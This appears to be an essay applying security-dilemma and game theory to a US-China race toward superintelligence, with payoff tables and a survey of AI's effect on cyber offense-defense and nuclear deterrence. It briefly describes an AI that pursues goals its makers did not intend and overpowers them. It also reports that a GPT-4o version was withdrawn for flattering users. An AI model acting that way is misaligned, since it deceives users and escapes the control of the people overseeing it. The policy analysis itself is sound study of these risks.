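In the third row, better shelters for the state's existing missiles cut the risk of restraint toward a greedy rival from 30% to 18%. In the last row, a greedy rival would win the race, so the risk of arming against it rises from 15% to 25%. This shows that restraint can be the safer choice even when it is dangerous, if arming is more dangerous.

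### The price of misjudging a reckless rival

The example assumes that the rival responds sensibly to what the state does. Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, thinks this assumption would endanger the first states to follow Glaser's advice. He also finds the offense-defense balance unhelpful and doubts that states can signal their intentions, but he sets these deeper objections aside to judge the theory on its own terms.

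Glaser himself accepts that great powers have often behaved recklessly. Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all started wars that destroyed them. Mearsheimer agrees that the world would be much more peaceful if nearly every state followed Glaser's advice. But governments will not all adopt it at once, so the first to do so will still have reckless neighbors. Such neighbors are hard to deter because they misread the balance of power or because domestic politics pushes them into foolish risks. Allies may arrive too late or be reckless themselves.

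Mearsheimer concludes that a prudent state in this position should try to become the strongest power in the system, though not a hegemon. It should be willing to take risks to gain or keep that lead, and should seriously consider preventive war against a rising power that might foolishly try to dominate the others.

The example above shows where this argument is strong. If restraint toward a greedy rival carried a risk of 60% instead of 30%, the tipping point would fall from 25% to 10%. The state would have to be very confident that its rival was not greedy before restraint became the safer choice.

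But Mearsheimer also says that reckless states are hard to deter, which weakens the case for arming against them because extra weapons may make the state only a little safer. If the new missiles reduced the 60% risk only to 55%, the tipping point would rise to 50%. Mearsheimer concedes that reckless states may respond to such a buildup by becoming more aggressive, but he argues that a much stronger state is less likely to be attacked and more likely to win quickly if it is. That may be true, but the state has to be able to get that far ahead, and whether it can is one of Glaser's material variables.

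Mearsheimer also complains that Glaser cannot explain how governments would come to follow his advice. Other defensive realists can at least partly explain reckless behavior. Jack Snyder, for example, argues that states behave foolishly abroad when powerful interest groups trade favors at home, and that democracies are less prone to this. Glaser's theory covers only what a rational state should do, and he accepts that when states act irrationally, his kind of realism needs another theory to explain their mistakes.

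This makes Glaser's theory a poor forecast of what Washington or Beijing will do, but its advice could still be sound if amended to account for Mearsheimer's warning. A government considering restraint should ask what would happen if its rival were reckless as well as greedy, and keep enough in reserve to survive being wrong.

### Arms control, unilateral defense and unilateral restraint

Glaser discusses three cooperative policies: arms control, unilateral defense and unilateral restraint. They differ mainly in how much a state needs from its rival.

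Arms control, in which both sides accept limits, is most useful when neither can safely hold back alone. For example, when offense has the advantage, a state that gave up its offensive weapons on its own would be exposed. If offensive and defensive weapons cannot be told apart, the two sides cannot ban only the offensive ones, but a limit on numbers may still prevent either side from gaining the superiority it would need to attack. Each side must also be able to detect cheating before it becomes dangerous.

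International institutions can help with detection, and Glaser argues that they can also make cooperation easier and let states show that they mean no harm. He thinks they have little power of their own because they reflect the interests of the states that create them. Even so, a state makes itself less safe if it fails to create an institution when one is the best means available.

A state can adopt unilateral defense without an agreement by buying forces that protect it and forgoing the ones it would need to attack. For this to work, the two kinds of force must be distinguishable, and defense must be cheap enough that the state can afford it no matter what its rival does. Glaser observes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of a cooperative policy even when a state adopts it alone.

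Glaser recommended something similar for American nuclear forces. According to *Books by Charles L. Glaser*, his own web page, he argued in 1990 that the United States should stop relying on threats that required the ability to destroy Soviet nuclear forces, and should stop trying to limit the damage from an all-out nuclear war. Both changes would have preserved America's ability to retaliate while making Soviet retaliation more certain. He thought they were more than twenty years overdue, so his argument did not depend on the improvement in relations then under way.

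Few states can do without offensive forces entirely, so Glaser distinguishes between offense that a state needs for its defense and offense that is optional. A rival is more likely to see hostile intentions behind the optional kind, though it may still have an innocent explanation. For example, the state may want a bargaining chip for arms talks, or its armed forces may have won a political argument at home.

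Unilateral restraint means having fewer forces than the state would otherwise think it needs. It is an option when weapons for attack and defense look alike, because the state has no purely defensive weapons to buy. It can reassure a rival, since a greedy state would be reluctant to take the same risk, but it leaves the state less protected. It suits a state that has either forces to spare or strong natural defenses, and that also has good reason to think its rival is a security seeker.

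Small steps reduce the danger here, as in Jervis's series of small bargains. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a government make a series of modest concessions without waiting for an agreement, invite its rival to respond in kind, and stop if the rival does not.

In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson compare unilateral action, formal negotiation and tacit bargaining, in which each side adjusts to the other without a written agreement. These strategies can fail even if both sides want to slow down, because governments misrepresent their plans, intelligence is incomplete, each side can misinterpret the other's actions, and leaders do not fully control their own armed forces. The historical examples all come from arms races that did not end in war, so they cannot show how often failed attempts at cooperation lead to war.

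### When fear is not the main cause

Restraint can relieve a rival's fear, but some rivalries have other causes. Jervis himself came to doubt that the Cold War was at root a security dilemma. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being stunned by an article, published around the early 2000s, in which Jervis concluded that it was not. When they met, Gavin asked him what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not, and whether he believed that such a thing existed. Jervis answered with questions of his own.

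The doubt matters because Jervis and Glaser drew many of their examples from the Cold War. If two powers want incompatible things, such as opposite political systems in the same countries, they will still have something to fight over after each has convinced the other that it will not attack.

Glaser's theory includes greedy states that are also afraid. Rivals with a real conflict of interest can make it worse by frightening each other, so they have reason to remove this added danger even if the conflict remains. The superpowers, for example, paused nuclear testing in 1958 without settling their larger quarrel. Greed and fear can also be hard to tell apart. Glaser notes that evidence that Germany wanted to expand before 1914 refutes the spiral model only if Germany had motives other than insecurity. This weakens the inference from Lieber's account of the First World War, since a state can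 plan a war of conquest because it is afraid.

If Jervis was right about the Cold War, a long and expensive arms race is not good evidence that both sides are security seekers. Restraint may make such a rivalry less dangerous without ending it.

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, shows that anarchy can leave states much worse off even without the uncertainty about motives that Glaser relies on. In his model, two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms can deter an attack or take territory, and they give a state more influence over other disputes. But every dollar a state spends on deterrence makes peace less attractive to it. Its rival then has to arm more to deter it, which makes peace less attractive to the rival too.

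Suppose two equal states each have an income of 100 a year and an even chance of winning a war between them. The winner would take both incomes, minus the 30% that the war destroyed, and would no longer need an army. War is therefore worth 70 a year on average (half of 140). If each state spends 20 on arms, peace is worth 80 and neither wants to attack. If deterrence comes to cost 35, peace is worth only 65, and a state that never wanted its neighbor's land may attack to avoid the cost of deterring that neighbor.

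Defensive realists can accept this argument, which gives rivals another reason to limit their arms together. Fearon finds that states can cooperate in this way only up to a point, because each must keep enough arms to make an attack on it unprofitable. In his model, reassurance cannot reduce arms below that level, even between two governments that understand each other's motives perfectly. They could save more only by making deterrence cheaper.

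## Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

In Jervis's terms, an AI race is a stag hunt if states prefer mutual restraint (CC) to racing ahead of a rival that is holding back (DC), and a prisoner's dilemma if they prefer to race ahead. A government's preference depends mainly on what it thinks the winner would get and how likely it thinks a race is to end in disaster.

### What the winner would get

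A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. People who expect AI to provide one usually have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an advocate of racing who argues that the winner takes all and that the loser could not build its own system in time to retaliate. President Trump has made a similar claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

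To a government that believes this, racing ahead of a restrained rival (DC) looks better, because the prize is lasting dominance, and holding back while the rival races (CD) looks worse, because the loser might never recover. In the earlier table of illustrative payoffs, a state needed 50% confidence in its rival's restraint to justify holding back. If DC rises from 3 to 3.75 and CD falls from 1 to −2, it needs 94%. If DC rises above 4, the value of mutual restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence is enough.

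In a 2016 formal model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competing teams skimp on safety to get ahead, and knowing more about each other's progress can make them more reckless. In 2022, Stafford and colleagues combined the security dilemma with economists' models of patent races and, according to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), found closely matched competitors especially dangerous.

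In more recent models, states choose whether to race at all. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people at most mental work. Each chooses a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. Speeding up improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country does it, both suffer a loss c. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. The expected gain from speeding up alone, before subtracting c, is 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2.4 and a stag hunt if it is above 2.4.

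Jervis thought that indefinite repetition could make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. AI may weaken this effect, because in the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI's arrival ends the game. Suppose a country that speeds up would gain 2 if AGI arrived in the current round, after subtracting its share of the loss from a disaster. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and each country sticks to one strategy, restraint is worthwhile as long as it yields about 0.2 more than speeding up in each round without AGI. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to yield 2 more. Governments that think AGI is close therefore have less reason to protect a long cooperative relationship.

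### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a crash program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind such proposals for the sake of argument and try to show that those same assumptions make racing self-defeating.

One assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. It also requires a way to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities is hard to dominate. The other is defensive realism, in which states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care most about survival, so they race to avoid being dominated.

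If both assumptions hold, Katzke and Futerman see three dangers. The most immediate is war between great powers. A nuclear-armed state that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack its rival's data centers and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberweapons, hoping that the war stays limited. Rivals might not attack if they did not understand superintelligence, but then the racing state would have little reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that would be difficult at the necessary scale. Rivals might also hold back if they expected to win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety.

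The next danger is losing control of the AI. An AI able to overpower every army would threaten its own makers if it pursued goals they did not intend, and the sudden leap needed for a decisive advantage would leave them little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if they did control it, the third danger would remain. The few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

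Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing against a restrained rival, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. By the threshold formula given earlier, a state with these payoffs need be only 11% confident that its rival will hold back. This supports their claim that inspection could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

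The low figure depends on scoring exploitation only one point worse than mutual racing. That fits poorly with their premise that being at an adversary's mercy is among the worst things that can happen to a state. If exploitation were scored −7 instead of 0, the state would need 50% confidence.

Another of their examples gives less reason to expect cooperation. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. Racing is then the safer choice. Stopping becomes safer only if the United States is more than 90% confident that China will not build one. However, the example leaves out war. If racing also carried a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, its total risk would be 23.5%, and stopping would be safer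 even if the United States trusted China no more than before.

Some of the argument's premises are weaker than others. Fearon doubts that AI could free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, winning the race would bring less advantage and rivals would have less reason to attack, but losing control of a very capable AI could still be disastrous. The premise that states behave as defensive realism predicts is also uncertain, since a greedy state might accept more danger to win.

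Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that rivals would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a program, and bombing a nuclear power over research that looks harmless is hard to imagine. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might be as alarmed by a rival's AI that was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Of the three risks, concentration of power probably deters governments least, because leaders who expect to control the AI may see that concentration as a benefit, whereas neither government would gain from losing control of the AI.

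### How much risk makes racing a bad bet

A simple calculation shows how large the danger has to be. Suppose winning the race is worth W, sharing the benefits of AI under mutual restraint is worth S, and racing carries a probability r of a disaster that costs L. A state that races against a restrained rival gets W if all goes well and loses L if it does not, so racing is worth (1 − r) × W − r × L on average. This is less than S when

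r > (W − S) / (W + L)

With W = 10, S = 6 and L = 100, the threshold is 4/110, or about 3.6%. Above it, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, even if it cares nothing for the rest of humanity. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Situation | W | S | L | Racing is worse if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 100 | 3.6% |
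| A milder disaster | 10 | 6 | 10 | 20% |
| Sharing is worth less | 10 | 2 | 100 | 7.3% |
| Winning is worth much more | 50 | 6 | 100 | 29% |

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They base this on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They put typical median estimates for extinction itself at around 5%. Both 15% and 5% exceed the 3.6% threshold. But the surveys concern advanced AI in general, and the threshold applies to the risk that racing adds. If careful development carried a 2% risk of the same disaster, racing would have to carry more than 5.6% to be the worse choice.

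Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gives reasons to think that racing adds danger. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers had days or weeks to examine new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures may explain some of the change. But companies were still releasing models with faults they could have found beforehand. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

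He expects much higher stakes as armed forces adopt AI, including wars that automated systems escalate before anyone can intervene. His evidence so far comes from commercial competition, much of it between American companies. A truce between Washington and Beijing would therefore remove only part of the pressure to cut corners, unless each government also restrained its own companies.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AGI race and concludes that the players will race however severe the potential catastrophe. In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In the paper's model, waiting does not make catastrophe any less likely, so its severity does not affect the decision. This reasoning is sound for a state whose rival will race no matter what, but two states that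 could both stop can reduce the danger together.

### When the two governments disagree about the risk

The estimated risk also determines how much a state must trust its rival. The next table keeps W = 10, S = 6 and L = 100. It assumes that a race by either side carries the same risk r, that two racing states are equally likely to win, and that losing without a disaster is worth 0. Mutual restraint is worth 6 in every case.

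| Estimated risk (r) | Racing against restraint (DC) | Both racing (DD) | Holding back alone (CD) | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 2.9 | −2 | None is enough |
| 5% | 4.5 | −0.25 | −5 | 76% |
| 10% | −1 | −5.5 | −10 | 39% |
| 20% | −12 | −16 | −20 | 18% |

Suppose one government puts the risk at 10% and the other at 2%. The more confident government is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race even if its rival holds back. The more cautious one is in a stag hunt, but if it knows what its rival believes, it will race too, because racing gives it −5.5 and holding back alone gives it −10. It does so even though it considers the race disastrous. The two governments can also end up racing if both privately put the risk at 10% but each thinks the other puts it at 2%.

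An agreement could still suit both governments. The confident government gets 6 from mutual restraint and only 2.9 from mutual racing, so it should be willing to sign a treaty that neither side could break unnoticed. The cautious government could also try to change its rival's mind by sharing evidence of the danger. Its word alone would not be very convincing, since a government that is losing the race has a reason to exaggerate the risks. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but accept that real governments may not.

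Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to the problem of controlling AI, even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to have an accident. Sharing solutions for AI would make a race less deadly, but it could also make racing more attractive. In the table, cutting the risk from 10% to 2% turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Stafford and colleagues similarly found that investment in safety encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Both states are still much better off racing at 2% than at 10%, so this effect is a poor reason to withhold safety research, but it does mean that safer technology cannot replace an agreement.

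### The case for racing

Some people accept that a race is dangerous but still prefer it because they think the prospect of defeat outweighs the danger of disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country becomes less secure if it slows down for safety and its rival does not, so both neglect safety. This makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, but largely by assumption, because the measure of security has no term for a disaster that would hurt both countries. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat is an immediate danger and loss of control a more distant one. Many officials may well think this way. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, compare this view to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a 10% or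 greater risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

Others fear that a rival would promise restraint and race in secret. The danger depends on how far a cheater could get before anyone noticed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes the chance that the first state to break an agreement would win the resulting race. If detection is quick, that chance may be close to 50%. With W = 10 and defeat worth 0, cheating would then be worth at most 5, less than the 6 from sharing. The game would be a stag hunt even if AI posed no risk of disaster. If detection is slow and the cheater is almost certain to win, only the fear of disaster can deter it.

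Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known advocates of racing, argues that safety depends on having a lead. A country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to make its AI controllable and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength, while a country that is barely ahead has no time for either. A large, secure lead might work as Aschenbrenner hopes. But Rendall and colleagues point out that China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States developed superintelligence, and that Washington would have to want to use its lead for safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest. The lead also might not last. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rivals would stay close behind even if AI laboratories were as secure as Los Alamos.

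Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Brundage, thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. Faster development could shorten that period if governments could see one another's progress, but that is hard because states that race usually have more to hide.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing to superintelligence at all. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and Beijing's public statements do not suggest that it is trying to get there first. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. If China is not racing, an American sprint could provoke it to start. But public behavior is weak evidence about a secret program, and Chinese companies are only months behind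 American ones, whatever their government intends.

### Whether a close race makes a truce easier

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong model in January 2025 strengthened the case for cooperation, although many Americans concluded that the United States should race harder. The paper imagines a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run if the opponent is at the starting line, but two runners who start side by side should agree to cancel the race. Similarly, evenly matched states have more reason to fear losing, so a truce that preserves the existing balance is worth more to them.

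Roussel and colleagues argue instead that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are closely matched. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its AI safe. The table shows the results of their formulas when the winner takes everything and a small lead in ability matters a lot. The harm from a disaster is given as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

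| Leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice | Both racing is stable if a disaster costs less than | Both pausing is stable if a disaster costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (evenly matched) | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 3.7 |

An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. For evenly matched states, a truce can be stable once the harm from a disaster would be 1.6 times the value of winning, which supports Goldstein and Salib. But a race can also be stable until the harm reaches 8.9 times that value, which supports Roussel and colleagues. Between these two figures, the states are in a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. A state with a commanding lead can accept a pause, but its rival may keep racing in the hope of overtaking it. A truce is harder to sustain when one state has a moderate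 lead than when the two are tied, because the state behind must fear disaster more before it will stop.

Goldstein and Salib recognize an exception to their argument. If better AI helps build still better AI, each step ahead is worth more than the last, and the leader has reason to race harder as its lead grows. Rendall and colleagues think this may already be starting, because AI now does a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI. If so, the leader will have less and less reason to accept a truce, and the best time to propose one is while neither country is far ahead.

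## Whether advanced AI favors attack or defense

When attacking is easy, states have more to fear from holding back and more to gain from racing ahead. The prospects for cooperation therefore depend heavily on how advanced AI will change the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend successfully. Analysts have predicted shifts in both directions. They disagree partly about what AI will be able to do and partly about what the balance is.

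### What the balance belongs to

In one version, which draws on Jervis, the balance is the same for every state in a given era, because it depends on whether the available weapons make attack easy or hard. Van Evera adds doctrine, alliances, geography and the popularity of governments, and defines the balance as the overall ease of conquest. Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann measure it for one pair of states at a time, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. A pair can then have two balances, one for each state as the attacker, because one state may be easier to invade than the other.

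Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, argues that strategic and tactical choices matter more than technology. In his account, modern attackers succeed when they spread out, hide, and use heavy fire to keep the defenders from shooting back. They do best against defenders who put too many troops near the front and keep no mobile reserve. The offense-defense balance would then depend on the particular campaign and the armies fighting it.

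Lynn-Jones reviews the objections to each version. Richard Betts called Van Evera's version a "gross megavariable", and other critics thought its claim that war is more likely when conquest is easy was nearly circular. Biddle's version is hard to use in advance because an army's skill may not be apparent until it fights. Lynn-Jones would count that skill as part of a state's power.

Measuring even the simplest version of the offense-defense balance would take ingenuity. Lynn-Jones imagines a yearly exercise at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander gets a fixed sum to spend on troops and conventional weapons, and the attacker's budget rises until the attack succeeds in, say, 70% of trials. If the defender had $100 million and the attacker needed $250 million, the ratio of attack to defense spending would be 2.5. The figure would be as rough as an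 official inflation rate, but it could show a trend.

Critics also doubt that the offense-defense balance has much effect on whether states go to war. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railways, artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology occasionally favors attack or defense, but that leaders' perceptions of the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. Van Evera disagrees, finding that war becomes more likely when conquest is easy or leaders think it is. Nuclear weapons gave defenders an enormous advantage, and the superpowers never fought each other directly, which fits Van Evera's view. But the superpowers also kept up an arms race that two secure defenders should not have needed, which supports Lieber's doubts.

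Lynn-Jones answers critics of the offense-defense balance by proposing that analysts choose the version that suits their question instead of looking for a single balance. He suspects that technology matters most when it gives one side an extreme advantage. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, also defends the concept, arguing that whether an attack can serve a state's aims depends on the dominant weapons in their geographic setting. This suggests judging the balance separately for each kind of conflict the United States and China might have.

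Knowing whether advanced AI favors attack or defense would not settle how dangerous the world will be. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) extends Fearon's model of arming under anarchy and finds that a larger offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under some conditions.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

Many cyberattacks start from a flaw in software, such as a line of code that lets a program write past the memory set aside for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills an attacker needs, which are finding the flaw and writing an exploit. An exploit is an input that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. Defenders also have to find the flaw, but then confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it.

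AI can help with all of this work, so its effect on the balance depends on which tasks it speeds up most. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a set of programs can fix 100 flaws a month and researchers report 80, so there is no backlog. If AI raises the reports to 1,000 and the volunteers work no faster, the backlog grows by 900 a month. A flaw in the backlog becomes more dangerous only if the list leaks or an attacker with similar tools also finds it. Once users install a fix, no attacker can use the flaw against them. Flaw-finding AI could therefore help attackers while repair is slow and defenders once repair catches up.

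Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense. Some of the opposing arguments closely parallel each other. For example, an attacker needs only one success, but may have to get through every layer of defense to achieve it. Attackers choose when and whom to strike, while defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. Lohn lists 44 ways in which AI may change cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them all. Comparing the costs of offense and defense would not give a clear answer either, because published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of about a million.

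The best recent evidence on repair comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to give selected companies and software developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. By then AI was already good at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

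Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The security firm VulnCheck tracked the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Anthropic's count | September 8, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
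| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | more than 1,650 |

In eight weeks, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 suspected software flaws and 15 fixes to its ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that maintainers had received 4,866 flaws that still had no recorded fix. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws they were recorded as receiving.

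The true number of fixes is higher, because the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). The ledger may also be out of date. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) noted that another Anthropic page listed 421 fixes when the ledger listed 202. But even several times the ledger's count would leave most of the reported flaws unfixed.

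The bottleneck is the time people need to check suspected flaws. By October, Anthropic's staff had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000, so the company began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Each false alarm takes time a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

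The duplicates may be a worse sign for defenders. Garrity attributes them to other people finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, independent searchers often find the same flaws, and some of those searchers could be hostile.

So far there is little sign of attackers taking advantage. VulnCheck counted 93,450 publicly recorded software flaws in 2026 by early November. It credited Anthropic with finding 442 of them and found that attackers had used two, or 0.45%. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic reports flaws privately, which gives defenders a head start, and the figure excludes flaws that a government has found and kept secret.

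Mythos's clearest advance was in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them measuring that skill, and placed the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Its advantage in finding flaws was harder to establish. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so some of the increase may reflect more searching.

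Better exploits help attackers most in the period after a fix becomes public and before everyone has installed it. Several of the tests resemble that situation, because they give the model a description of a known flaw and ask it to write the attack. Epoch AI concludes that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. A working exploit also helps defenders, because it proves that a flaw is real and saves maintainers from investigating a false alarm.

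AI's effect on the balance between attack and defense will also vary with the target. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But according to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Lohn notes that banks and large technology firms can pay skilled people to watch their networks around the clock, which smaller organizations cannot afford. American water and transport systems are numerous, varied, and mostly controlled by state and local governments. A rival could therefore gain the power to disrupt daily life without being able to break into the best-protected military networks.

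The 2026 figures are consistent with a temporary advantage for attackers, mainly because software flaws are fixed slowly. The advantage is also uneven between the United States and China, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 lagged far behind the strongest models at writing exploits. China therefore has reason to worry about American AI now, while the United States has reason to worry about the next Chinese models.

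### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons favor defenders as long as a state can still retaliate after an attack. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to change this. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the American population and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear arsenal now makes it fairly safe from invasion. Even a rival that used AI to build a far larger economy or better drones would still risk losing cities if it invaded.

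To escape this risk, a state would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterward. Destroying them before launch would mean finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same moment. If the enemy has 200 weapons and each has an independent 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all is only about 13%. At 99.9% per weapon, it rises to about 82%, which still leaves an 18% chance that at least one survives.

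These figures are invented, and Fearon argues that no real attacker could know the true ones. The operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. AI could improve the simulations, but its owner would have little way to check whether they were right. Fearon also draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining the signals from so many sensors may be beyond any computer, however advanced. The defender can make the task harder with cheap decoys, or by choosing its moves at random, since an AI cannot predict a coin that a general tosses in private.

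Fearon thinks a near-perfect defense would be even harder to achieve. The enemy could use missiles that change course unpredictably, surround them with decoys, or smuggle small bombs into the country. Russia has already responded to American missile defenses in this way, and its worries about them seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel long distances underwater. If AI made the oceans transparent, the great powers could move their missile submarines to lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

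Many analysts expect AI to transform warfare. Fearon quotes Bill Drexel, who writes that AI promises to "revolutionize warfare even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons". An AI might defeat deterrence by disabling the systems that carry launch orders. Fearon proposes isolating those systems from outside networks much more rigorously. He admits that he has no remedy for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, but he thinks a country facing such an AI would have even bigger problems.

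Fearon's case is weaker on timing, because most of his remedies take years to build and a sudden leap in AI might leave a rival only months. He grants that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against unchanged forces, and that a state might be slow to respond. States with few submarines or mobile launchers would be most at risk.

Some of the remedies are also dangerous. A missile that cannot receive commands after launch is safe from hackers, but nobody can call it back. Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence could be risky as well as expensive.

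Fear of AI could also be destabilizing even if the technology itself is not. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, so even a mistaken belief could set off a preventive war. Fearon thinks a deliberate strike out of the blue is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. His argument gives a well-armed state good reason not to panic about a rival's AI, but it will help keep the peace only if that state's leaders believe it.

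### What drones suggest about conventional war

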